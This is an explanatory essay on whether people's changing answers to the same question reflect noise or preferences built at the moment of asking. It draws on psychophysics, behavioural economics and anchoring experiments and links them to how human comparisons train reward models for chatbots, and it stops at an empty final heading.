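# Whether inconsistent repeated answers reveal preferences constructed at the moment of asking

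## What are the two explanations of a changed answer?

Retest inconsistency occurs when a person answers the same question differently on two occasions. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1920s, and they disagree about its cause. Some treat it as measurement error, meaning that the person has a preference but reports it imperfectly. Others hold that people often have no preference until they are asked, and then construct one. The dispute now matters in practice because companies train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) partly on people's judgments of which of two replies is better.

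One such person might be a rater, someone who compares or scores AI outputs to produce training or evaluation data. She is comparing two replies to a user who asked a chatbot whether to lend a large sum to a brother who never repaid an earlier loan. Reply A is warm and dwells on the user's relationship with the brother. Reply B is short and advises against the loan. On Monday the rater prefers A. On Thursday she sees the same pair again without recognising it and prefers B.

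On the noise explanation, she has a settled preference, meaning a ranking or valuation that a person holds before anyone asks and keeps between occasions. Suppose she ranked A over B before Monday and still did on Thursday. Her Thursday answer misreported that preference because of noise, which is variation in answers that leaves the underlying preference unchanged. She may have slipped with the mouse, lost attention, or read so hastily that B seemed kinder than it is. If she judged the pair fifty times, she would choose A most of the time.

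On the construction explanation, she had no ranking of A and B before Monday. Her answers expressed constructed preferences, which she formed while answering from whatever the question and the setting brought to mind. On Monday, a quarrel in her own family may have led her to give warmth more weight. On Thursday, she had just read forty long replies and welcomed a short one. Neither answer is a mistake, because she had no earlier ranking to misreport. If she answered fifty times, we could still count how often she chose each reply, but that frequency would partly reflect the mix of circumstances in which she answered.

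She may also have no view and not form one, clicking only because the form requires it. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, an idea that goes back to Philip Converse's 1964 work on political opinion. Unlike a constructed preference, a non-attitude doesn't depend on the features of the options. Adding a kind sentence to reply B, for example, may shift a constructed preference towards B but won't shift a non-attitude. So only the constructed preference carries some information about what the rater cares about.

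Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the human judgments used to train language models, use the content of a reply to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. They expect non-attitudes where a reply offers no plausible basis for a preference, as with a routine greeting. They expect constructed preferences where a reply involves real considerations (reasons or associations that count for or against an option when they come to mind) but people can legitimately judge it in several ways, as with a neutral answer to a controversial question. They concede that the two categories overlap strongly. Content is also an imperfect guide because a bored rater can click at random on the loan replies too. Some response formats force her to pick a side even when she has no preference. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the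 training method, describes an eight-point scale from early work on chatbots that has no midpoint, so she cannot report a tie.

### Where the two views come from

An early and precise version of the noise view appears in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that an observer gives different judgments about the same pair on successive occasions, and concluded that the observer's inner reaction to a specimen fluctuates. He called this reaction a "discriminal process" and declined to say whether it was mental, neural or chemical. Each specimen has a most common reaction, which fixes its value S on a psychological scale, and a spread of reactions around that value. On a given occasion the observer has reaction a to specimen A and reaction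 b to specimen B, and judges A better if a − b is positive. When the two scale values are close relative to the spread, b will sometimes exceed a, and the judgment will reverse even though neither scale value has changed.

In the simplest version of the law, all specimens have the same spread, the reactions to the two specimens in a pair vary independently, and the spread is the unit of measurement:

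S_A − S_B = √2 · x_AB

Here x_AB is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of occasions on which the observer prefers A. If she prefers A 75% of the time, x_AB is about 0.67 and A lies about 0.95 units above B. If she prefers A half the time, the distance is zero. An observer at 75% who judges independently on each occasion will give different answers on 37.5% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even though, on the noise explanation, her preference has not changed.

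Thurstone, however, claimed less than the noise explanation needs. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it so that the reactions would form a normal distribution. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, another 1927 paper, he wrote that there is no objective criterion for the correctness of such judgments, and that his proportions are only proportions of similar judgments. A laboratory balance can show that an observer misjudged a weight, but no instrument can show that she misjudged the excellence of handwriting or the merit of advice about a loan. Anyone who calls the rater's Thursday answer an error is assuming, beyond the arithmetic, that the centre of her fluctuating reactions is what she really prefers.

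The construction view grew out of experiments on gambles and other choices that began in the late 1960s. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed them in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) and described a growing view that asking for a preference often creates it. He opened with a joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used in 1990. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Values might similarly be like body temperature, which people report as best they can and possibly with bias, or like the multiplication table, which people know directly. Or they might not exist until people are asked about them, which Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence favoured.

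Slovic limited his thesis to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. It gives no reason to think that people construct simple, familiar preferences, such as a taste for coffee, anew each time. He also did not regard construction as random. People start from a number and adjust it, rely on the attribute that matters most to them, or ignore whatever the options have in common. Because these strategies use real features of the options, his thesis is about constructed preferences and has little bearing on non-attitudes.

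### Why Slovic tested procedures and not repetitions

Slovic could not use retest inconsistency to decide between the two explanations, because a model like Thurstone's already predicts it. He relied instead on procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) illustrate the idea with two ways of finding the heavier of two objects. One can put them on the two sides of a pan balance and watch which side goes down, or weigh each separately on a sliding scale. Both instruments may be a little unsteady, but over many weighings they will show the same object to be heavier, because each object has a weight.

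If a preference is like a weight, then choosing between two options and pricing each one should give the same order, apart from noise. Often they do not. In a preference reversal, people choose one gamble but price the other higher. Random errors around a single ranking should not favour one gamble in choosing and the other in pricing, unless the errors are themselves lopsided. Slovic paired the requirement that different procedures give the same order with description invariance, the requirement that preferences not depend on how the options are described. Without both, he wrote, nobody can represent a person's preferences as maximising utility, which economic theories of choice set out to do.

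A failure of procedure invariance is evidence against random noise around one ranking, but it doesn't show that no ranking existed. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy on carpet also fails the test, but the person standing on it still has a weight. Likewise, someone may have a definite ranking that their choices reflect accurately and their prices distort, or the reverse. (When Slovic says that people "overprice" a gamble, he doesn't imply that their choices show the true preference.) Passing the test doesn't show that a ranking already existed either, because a rater who forms her judgment afresh each time from the same considerations will also look stable.

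### Four claims that people run together

The word "constructed" tends to blur several claims about what the loan rater had in her head before Monday. The table keeps them apart.

| Claim | Before Monday | What happened | Status of her two answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absence | No preference between A and B | Each question prompted a new one, or a mere click | Neither reports an earlier preference |
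| Sharpening | A vague lean, say towards kind replies | Answering made the lean definite, in different ways | Both are compatible with the lean |
| Misreport | A definite preference for A | She still preferred A on Thursday but answered B | Monday's is accurate, Thursday's is not |
| Change | A definite preference for A | By Thursday she had come to prefer B | Both were accurate when she gave them |

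The noise explanation is the misreport claim limited to random errors: the person already has a preference, but their reports of it vary by chance. It excludes systematic misreporting, because asking again in the same way would repeat that distortion rather than average it out. The strict construction explanation requires that the person had no preference before being asked.

Much of what Slovic describes seems to me to fall somewhere between absence and sharpening.

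He cites David Krantz's description of people as solving problems without firm trade-offs or values. The rater may have been sure for years that kindness and frankness are both good, and still have no rate at which she trades one for the other. In that case, she had a preference about kindness before Monday but none between A and B. Two researchers who agree on all this could still disagree about whether to call her preference settled.

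The simple contrast between noise and construction leaves out a third possibility, which may be common: the rater's preference changed. Her own brother may have defaulted on a loan between the two questions, for example. Lambert notes that human preferences drift with experience, and that they can shift while a rater labels many examples in a row. Anyone who thinks that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table has almost no other way to explain a different answer. A researcher can make a change in preference less likely by asking again after ten minutes instead of three days, but the rater is then more likely to remember what she said.

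### How comparisons train a reward model

Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as having three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions and follow their instructions. They then collect comparisons like the loan rater's and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them in place of a human rater, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

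The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A, and r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 for reply A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula, by lowering the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons. The formula has the same structure as Thurstone's model but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

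The formula assumes the noise explanation. In Lambert's account, each item has a latent strength, and the preferences people express are "a noisy reflection" of those strengths. The scores depend only on the prompt and the reply, so the formula has no term for the elicitation context, which is everything about how a question is put except the options: wording, order, response scale, interface and earlier questions. The formula therefore assumes procedure invariance, which Slovic treated as something to test. Given only the loan rater's two answers, training would push the scores of A and B towards equality, because the total penalty is lowest there. It would do so whether she slipped on Thursday, changed her mind, wavered between two good reasons or clicked blindly both times.

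Developers also pool judgments from many people, and the same rater rarely judges the same output twice. Thurstone formulated his law first for one observer who judges each pair many times. He considered its extension to a group, with one judgment per person, "not so certain" for material such as handwriting, but accepted it for practical purposes as long as prejudices for or against particular elements did not split the group. Raters who disagree about whether a chatbot should be warm or blunt are split in this way, and developers who use a single set of scores treat that disagreement as if it were one person's inconsistency.

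Ghafouri and colleagues write that the standard method assumes each person has a preference about a reply, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the signal when people disagree. They accept this as a reasonable approximation when one reply is clearly better, but doubt it for judgments about values.

AI models now supply many of the comparisons. Each costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for one made by a person, but Lambert reports that developers still use human judgments in preference training and evaluation. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise write that preference data remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

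Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI-generated data is that human data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI-generated data are the opposite. For human data, the rule relies on the noise explanation. If raters instead construct their preferences from the elicitation context, and thousands of them use the same interface and instructions, some of that context's influence will shift all their answers in the same direction, and collecting more answers will not remove it.

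## Can noise around a settled preference produce the changes seen?

Noise around a settled preference can easily make a person contradict herself, and a short calculation gives the rate. Suppose the loan rater favours reply A and chooses it with probability p each time she judges the pair. Over two occasions she picks A and then B with probability p(1 − p), and B and then A with the same probability. The chance that her two answers differ is therefore

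2p(1 − p)

If she always chooses A, the rate is zero. If she chooses A half the time, it is 50%, the highest rate possible when her answers are independent and p doesn't change. p depends on the difference in value between the two replies. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the following rates.

| Lead of A over B | Chance of choosing A (p) | Chance that two answers differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
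| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

Disagreement between repeated answers rises as the values of the two options converge, but it levels off near 50%. A rater with no preference contradicts herself 50% of the time, and one who favors one option 62 to 38 does so 47% of the time. A researcher would need about two thousand repeated questions to tell the two raters apart reliably.

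### A worked example

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

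A disagreement rate of 32% fits a model in which each participant favours one reply in every pair and picks it with probability p = 0.8, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The matching p is about 0.85 for strong first preferences and about 0.71 for slight ones. This order is expected if people say "slightly" when they value the two replies almost equally.

The same 68% agreement rate would arise if participants had perfectly settled preferences on 36% of the pairs and answered the other 64% as if by tossing a coin. Only the coin-flip pairs would produce disagreements, and they would do so half the time, so the overall disagreement rate would again be 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32.

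Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. If p is 0.8 on every pair, all three answers match with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. With the mixture of settled and coin-flip pairs, they match with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52. Three answers to a two-way question either all match or split two to one, and in a two-to-one split, exactly two of the three pairs of answers disagree. The disagreement rate therefore determines the share of unanimous triples, whatever causes the disagreement.

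Asking four times barely distinguishes the two possibilities if the researcher counts only unanimous answers, which make up 41.1% of cases when p is 0.8 throughout and 44% with the mixture. Detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 2,300 pairs. Even splits are more informative, because participants would divide their answers two and two on 15% of pairs when p is 0.8 throughout and on 24% with the mixture. About 150 pairs would be enough to detect that difference.

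But such an experiment would show only how p varies from pair to pair, not what produces it. A rater who chooses A 80% of the time may have a ranking that she misreports one time in five, or she may construct her preference afresh each time from considerations that favour A four times in five. If she chooses each reply in a pair half the time, she may have long valued the two equally, she may construct conflicting preferences, or she may have a non-attitude and click at random.

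The two possibilities imply different limits on prediction. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a model that predicts which reply a new participant will call much better. It was right 72.8% of the time, which the researchers describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. That rate is the upper limit on accuracy only if coin flips cause all the disagreement. If p is 0.85 on every pair, someone who knew each participant's favoured reply could predict 85% of the answers. A model that clearly beat 73.9% would therefore be evidence against the coin-flip version.

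These calculations all assume that p stays the same between occasions, that the answers are independent, and that nobody remembers what they said. The last assumption is doubtful because participants were reading replies about their own lives. If they remembered and repeated a quarter of their answers, they agreed with themselves on only 57% of the rest, and the estimate of p falls from 0.8 to about 0.69.

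The response scale, by contrast, lowered the agreement rate, because the researchers counted a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to agree even though the participant had not reversed her preference. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 77%, and a gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six. An AI model had also selected pairs whose replies differed substantially, so the rate may not apply to ordinary pairs.

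### What researchers count as noise

The single number p can stand for several mechanisms. The simplest is a slip, which economists call a tremble, where a person has some fixed probability of picking the option she likes less, whatever the options are. Slips alone would make people equally inconsistent on every question, but people are more inconsistent on some questions than others. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, had 103 participants in Zurich choose between 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each, in random order. The average participant was inconsistent on only 1.5% of the pairs that earlier researchers had classed as easy, because one lottery was clearly better, and on 50.5% of those classed as hard. A slip rate below half a percent would explain the results for the easy pairs, but the hard pairs would need a rate of about 16%.

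The contrast makes more sense if errors become more common as the values of two options get closer, as they do in Thurstone's model. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated each participant's attitude to risk from 20 separate choices, then used it to estimate how much that participant valued each lottery. Across the 37 pairs of lotteries, people chose more consistently when the two values were further apart, with a correlation of 0.71.

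One proposed mechanism is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option until the running total crosses a threshold. When the options' values are close, the total drifts slowly and is more likely to cross the wrong threshold. Errors may also arise earlier, in perception. Some economists argue that people perceive even printed sums of money with random error, much as the loan rater may have misread the tone of reply B.

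Noise from limited effort differs from the other kinds. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, assume that people put in more effort when a choice matters and less when it is difficult or they are tired. They studied 1,224 Canadian high school seniors, who each made 55 choices between lotteries. Some choices were in lists with an easily visible pattern, and others were in a more complex layout. For each pair of lotteries, there is a level of risk aversion at which a person should be indifferent between the two. Whether a student was above or below that level explained 75% of the variation in choices on the simpler lists, but only 20% in the complex layout.

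Ignoring effort biased the median student's estimated risk aversion by about 50% on the complex tasks. For example, a student who would choose the safer lottery in 90% of the tasks if she paid attention, but who clicks at random on a third of them, will choose it in about 77% and look less cautious than she is. Belzil and Jagelka note that this bias persists when researchers repeat the measurement. Averaging therefore does not recover the preference, even though carelessness is random on each occasion.

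Belzil and Jagelka also warn against concluding from unstable answers that true preferences don't exist. That seems right, but their model assumes such preferences, so it can't show that they exist. Their better evidence is that risk aversion estimated from two-way choices predicted how the same students chose among several lotteries at once. Something about the students carried over between tasks, but it might have been either a settled ranking or a general caution from which they worked out each answer.

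Slips, errors between close values, misperception and carelessness all leave the preference itself alone. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call such variation response noise when it arises after a person has valued the options. They contrast it with preference noise, in which the values themselves fluctuate:

α = α\* + η

Here α is the person's attitude to risk on one occasion, α\* is the centre around which it varies, and η is a random shift that averages zero. Without response noise, the person always chooses the option they prefer at that moment. Bhatia and Loomes think people have both preference noise and response noise. Response noise alone would make people choose plainly inferior options much more often than they do, and with preference noise alone they would never choose them.

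Preference noise is very similar to construction. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) describes a shopper choosing a camera who, from one occasion to the next, may recall different facts, attend to different features, weigh them differently or combine the weights in another way. The paper calls this noise, though Slovic would have called much the same process construction. The shopper's preference of the moment does change, so by the definition in the previous section this counts as noise only if her real preference is α\*.

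It is still disputed whether α\* is a fact about the person, with the shifts around it incidental, or only the average over the situations in which she happened to choose. If it is only an average, different situations would give a different α\*. Experiments by Lee and colleagues concern the size of the fluctuations. Their participants chose between electronic gadgets in every possible pairing, and the researchers counted cycles, in which a person prefers the first gadget to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. People produced fewer cycles when the setting encouraged emotional reactions, for example by showing the gadgets in colour instead of black and white. So the elicitation context affects the amount of noise, but this does not yet show that it changes α\*.

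### Switching on purpose

A person may also give different answers because she wants to. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this by asking 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries. The students first answered ten questions several times each, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. Later they answered seven of the ten again, three times in a row, after being told that the questions would be repeated. The experimenters paid out on one randomly drawn round, so nobody could collect on several different bets.

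When the repeats were far apart, 90% of participants switched at least once, and 71% did even when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the switching occurred on questions without an obvious winner, such as a choice between a lottery paying 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens with equal chances and one paying 19, 32, 38 or 86. Hardly anyone switched when one lottery paid 23, 23, 30 or 30 tokens and the other paid 5, 5, 5 or 31.

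Forgetting can't explain the switches between consecutive questions, and fresh deliberation can't easily explain them either. On hard questions, participants took a median of 7 seconds over the first of the three answers and 2 seconds over each of the others. The repeats took about as long when one lottery was better in every respect, so participants probably spent most of those 2 seconds moving the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva also asked participants afterwards why they had switched. Of the 52 switchers whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 had switched deliberately, 6 had changed their minds and 1 was indifferent, and nobody described switching as a mistake.

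Indifference is a poor explanation for most of this. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a coin toss, yet 29% of participants paid a token (five cents) at least once to let the computer choose for them. Exact indifference should also be rare. In a later experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed and varied the other row by row. Most participants mixed the two in most questions, over ranges of values the researchers call "very large".

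Indecision and a taste for mixing are harder to separate. One participant wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try", which sounds like indecision. About 70% of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options, and about 10% mentioned handing the decision over. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a review of later experiments, adds that the desire to mix correlates across different kinds of choice, as would be expected of a personal taste.

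But in the model Agranov and Ortoleva use to explain their results, the taste for mixing comes from something like indecision. The person has several utility functions and values each lottery by whichever one gives it the lowest value. If one lottery looks bad by one standard and the other looks bad by another, a mixture of the two is tolerable by both. Someone with a single utility function would have no reason to hedge. The loan rater may be in the same position, with kindness and frankness as the two standards.

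Agranov and Ortoleva considered whether participants were forming their preferences during the experiment. They rejected the idea because switching should then have become rarer, and most participants were still switching near the end. This is evidence against preferences that form once and then stay fixed, but not against preferences that people build anew each time. When the repeats were far apart, participants still spent a median of 6 or 7 seconds on the hard questions, which is enough time for some fresh thought.

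Deliberate switching may not explain ordinary retest inconsistency. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes like to mix their answers when an experimenter makes that option obvious, but they add that announcing the repeats may itself suggest that variety is welcome. They dispute the claim that closeness in value cannot account for the switching. Average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs of lotteries and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so "hard" largely meant "close in value". Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used 37 new pairs with differences between those two ranges, and the inconsistency rate, 16%, also fell between the rates for the hard and easy pairs.

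After the repeated choices, participants could also choose a mix openly by picking an urn of four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. In 945 cases, a participant picked an urn that represented both lotteries. The mix matched the proportions in which she had chosen the same two lotteries earlier in only 15% of those cases. Some mismatch is expected by chance, because someone who wants equal shares and tosses a mental coin four times will get two of each only 37.5% of the time. But perfect mental coins would have produced a match in about 40% of the cases.

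The largest group of mismatches comes from the 472 cases in which a participant wanted three balls for the lottery with the higher average payout and one for the other. In 334 of these (71%), the participant had shown no such variety earlier, choosing the higher-paying lottery all four times. If participants had chosen by flipping a mental coin weighted three to one toward that lottery, this would have happened 32% of the time.

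Noise may also explain much of the mixing that people choose. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the causes of this mixing and found that stochastic choice explained most of it, while incomplete preferences and a real taste for mixtures explained little. Deliberate switching is unlikely in the loan rater's case anyway, because the rater did not recognise the pair on Thursday.

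### When random noise leaves a pattern

The argument from preference reversals relied on the assumption that random errors cancel out unless they are lopsided. But Bhatia and Loomes show that even symmetric noise can have lopsided effects.

In Bhatia and Loomes's example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. She values a sum x at x^α, so she prefers the certain $5 whenever α is below 1. Her α varies around 0.9, with all values between 0.4 and 1.4 equally likely, so she prefers the $5 in 60% of moments. Bhatia and Loomes then add response noise, using the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. With this noise she chooses the gamble 53% of the time, so inferring her preference from her more frequent choice would give the wrong answer.

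This happens because response noise overturns her mild preference for the $5 in cautious moments more often than her strong preference for the gamble in bold ones. When α is 1.4, the gamble is worth about 3 units more than the $5, and she chooses it 95% of the time. When α is 0.4, the $5 is worth about 0.65 units more, and she takes the gamble by mistake 34% of the time. Both sources of noise are symmetric, so the tilt comes from the curved function that turns α into value.

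The same mechanism can produce apparent impatience. Bhatia and Loomes simulate a person whose discount rate fluctuates but who otherwise treats all delays consistently. She chooses $5 now over $10 in a week 79% of the time, but when both payments are moved three months later, she chooses the smaller one only 48% of the time. Psychologists usually take such a reversal as a sign that people give special weight to the present, but it occurs here even though the simulated person gives the present no special weight.

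A systematic pattern therefore does not by itself rule out noise. But in these examples the experimenter changes the sums, odds or dates in the options. If the options stay the same and only an irrelevant cue changes, the choice probabilities in the model also stay the same unless the cue alters the noise. This makes cue effects harder to explain by noise than lopsided choices.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and label orderly behaviour as noise because their model can't describe it. In *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026) examined four studies in which people repeatedly divided money between two assets at changing prices. They fitted each person's choices with a standard economic model with two parameters for preferences and one for noise. Separately, they measured how far the person's choices contradicted one another, and how much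 worse the fit became when they allowed only the kinds of preferences the model can describe.

Fitted noise was higher for people whose choices contradicted one another more and for people whose choices fit the model poorly. Poor fit was associated with higher noise even among people whose choices contained no detectable contradiction. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi used three of the studies to predict the fitted noise in the fourth. Contradiction and poor fit together explained 82% of its variation, compared with 33% for contradiction alone. Simulated people who followed a rule of thumb outside the model received much higher noise estimates, although their choices were no less consistent with one another.

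This finding weakens a common argument for settled preferences. A researcher may report that a standard utility function plus noise accounts for people's choices, but the noise term will absorb anything systematic that the function omits, including effects of the elicitation context. The finding does not explain away retest inconsistency, because the prices changed from round to round and it concerns fitted noise rather than two answers to the same question.

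### Observations on which the explanations differ

A disagreement rate fits both explanations, and so do many lopsided patterns. A researcher can learn more by keeping the options fixed and varying the time between questions, what comes before them, or some detail that shouldn't matter. Researchers have already tested the assumption that answers are independent. Bhatia and Loomes cite experiments by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum which suggest that a person's preferences at one moment depend on what they were shortly before, as if α took a random walk. Birnbaum's true-and-error models allow for this. They treat a person's true preferences as fixed within a block of questions and count departures from them as errors, but some versions let the true preferences change between blocks.

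The table sets out four observations that bear on the choice between noise and construction, each with a complication that could mislead a researcher.

| Observation | Noise around a settled preference | Construction when asked | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant cue comes first, such as an arbitrary number before a pricing question | Answers may vary more, but around the same centre | Answers shift in the direction of the cue | A cue can also distort the report of a settled preference |
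| The person has just answered a related question | The earlier answer makes no difference | Considerations from the earlier question carry over | People may repeat themselves to look consistent |
| More time passes, up to the years between waves of a survey panel | Agreement stays the same once memory has faded | Agreement falls as circumstances diverge | A settled preference can change |
| The researcher averages many answers | The average approaches the same value in every context | The average approaches a different value in each context | Limited effort also biases the average, by an amount that varies with the task |

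## What do random price anchors show about where valuations come from?

If people price goods by consulting a settled valuation, seeing an arbitrary number first should not change the average price they give. Psychologists call such a number an anchor if it pulls the later judgment towards it. In a well-known 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had considered 10%, and 45% among those who had considered 65%.

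A random number can sway people's guesses about the composition of the United Nations, which is not very surprising because few people know it. It is more surprising if a random number sways what they will pay, because economists usually assume that a shopper knows what a keyboard or a bottle of wine is worth to her, even if she knows nothing else about it.

### Orderly prices from arbitrary numbers

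Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested that assumption in six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They first showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) six products: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a dollar price. For each product, she said whether she would buy it at that price and then stated the most she would pay.

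Either answer could lead to a real purchase. For the stated maximum, the experimenters drew a price at random, and the student bought the product at that price if it was below her maximum. Understating her maximum could not lower the price and might make her miss a good deal, so she did best to state what the product was worth to her.

Students whose digits fell in the lowest fifth would pay $16.09 on average for the keyboard, and students in the highest fifth would pay $55.64. For the cheaper wine, the averages were $8.64 and $27.91. Yet more than 95% of students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the cheaper one. On average, both groups would pay about 35% more for the better wine than for the cheaper one, although the highest fifth's prices were about three times as high. Ariely and his co-authors called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the overall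 level of a person's valuations depends on an arbitrary starting point but the valuations are orderly relative to one another.

The students may not have known how good the products were or what shops charged for them. To remove both uncertainties, the researchers used an unpleasant, high-pitched scream played through headphones. They had 132 people, mostly MIT students, listen to it for 30 seconds. Some participants then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, some considered the same question for 50 cents, and the rest saw no number. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, going through the three durations three times.

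People asked for an average of 59.60 cents to listen to the sound after the high anchor, 39.82 cents after the low one and 43.87 cents after none. They had already heard the sound, but it had no market price to guide them. The gap between the groups was no smaller at the end of the nine rounds than at the start. In every group, people asked for more money to hear longer sounds, and the amounts rose in about the same proportions. Across the whole sample, they asked for about 28 cents for 10 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds. Someone who saw only the prices and durations could have concluded that people knew exactly how much avoiding the sound was worth to them.

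Participants might still have taken the experimenters' choice of 10 or 50 cents as a hint, or answered carelessly because so little money was at stake. Ariely and colleagues therefore made the sounds ten times as long and the payments ten times as large for another 90 students, and used the first three digits of their social security numbers as the anchor. Students with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and students with high numbers asked for $5.76.

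The prices in this experiment also depended on the order of the sounds. Students who began with the 600-second sound asked for $5.16, and those who began with the 100-second sound asked for $3.78, so the price was only 1.4 times as high for a sound six times as long. In the third question, each group priced the sound the other had started with. Students who had begun with the shortest sound now asked for $7.15 for 600 seconds, while those who had begun with the longest asked for $2.01 for 100 seconds. Duration thus had little effect on the first price, but later prices depended strongly on how much longer or shorter the sound was than the first one.

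Markets might correct such prices, so 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders heard the sound and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Average bids for the three durations were 24, 38 and 67 cents after an anchor of 10 cents, and 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11 after an anchor of one dollar. Over nine rounds, students learned from rivals who had seen the same arbitrary anchor, so bids within each group converged, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not move closer to each other.

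The last two experiments concern the order of anchors and the role of money. In one, 44 students priced three different sounds of similar unpleasantness, with a new anchor before each. Half saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and half saw the same amounts in reverse. For the third sound, the group that started with 90 cents asked for 63.1 cents, while the group that started with 10 asked for 45.3, even though it had just seen 90. If people treated anchors as information, the order should have made little difference by then, and if they merely followed the latest number, the second group should have asked for more. In the other experiment, 59 people in Berkeley chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the sound for various lengths of time. To avoid the drink, people who had first considered one minute of sound would endure up to 82 seconds on average, and those who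 had first considered three minutes would endure 162. So the effect does not depend on people finding it hard to price discomfort.

### How one answer fixes the next

In Ariely and his co-authors' explanation, a shopper has no exact value for a bottle of wine, only a range of prices she would find acceptable. She buys the bottle if the price is below the range and refuses if it is above. A price inside the range doesn't settle the decision, but she has to answer anyway, and she then makes her later answers fit that one.

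"Coherent Arbitrariness" gives the example of a student whose social security number ends in 25 and who would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She could accept or refuse either bottle at $25. Suppose she says, for whatever reason, that she would buy the average wine at that price. She must then also agree to pay $25 for the rare wine, since a rare wine must be worth more than an average one. When she states her maximum prices, both must be above $25 and the rare wine's must be higher. Her price for the average wine must therefore fall between $25 and $30, a fifth of the original range. If she had refused the first offer, she could have priced the same bottle anywhere from $5 to $25 without contradicting herself.

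This account explains why people's prices are coherent better than it explains why the anchor affects them. A student who refuses the wine at $80 learns only that it is worth less than $80 to her, which rules out nothing in the range of values she finds acceptable. Yet students with high numbers stated higher prices. Ariely and his co-authors don't settle why. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes two possible explanations. People may start from the anchor and adjust until they reach an acceptable value, so that someone who starts at $80 stops near the top of her range and someone who starts at $2 stops near the bottom. Or they may ask themselves whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind reasons that favour it. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found signs of this when they asked people about the average price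 of a German car. After a high anchor, people recognised words such as "Mercedes" faster than words such as "Golf", and after a low anchor the pattern reversed.

On the second account, a price is plainly a constructed preference, because the person builds it from the considerations the anchor brings to mind. On the adjustment account, she searches her range from one end and stops early. Under both accounts, she already has a range before she sees the anchor, which is closer to sharpening, as the term is used in the table of four claims, than to having no preference at all.

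### What a consistent answer proves

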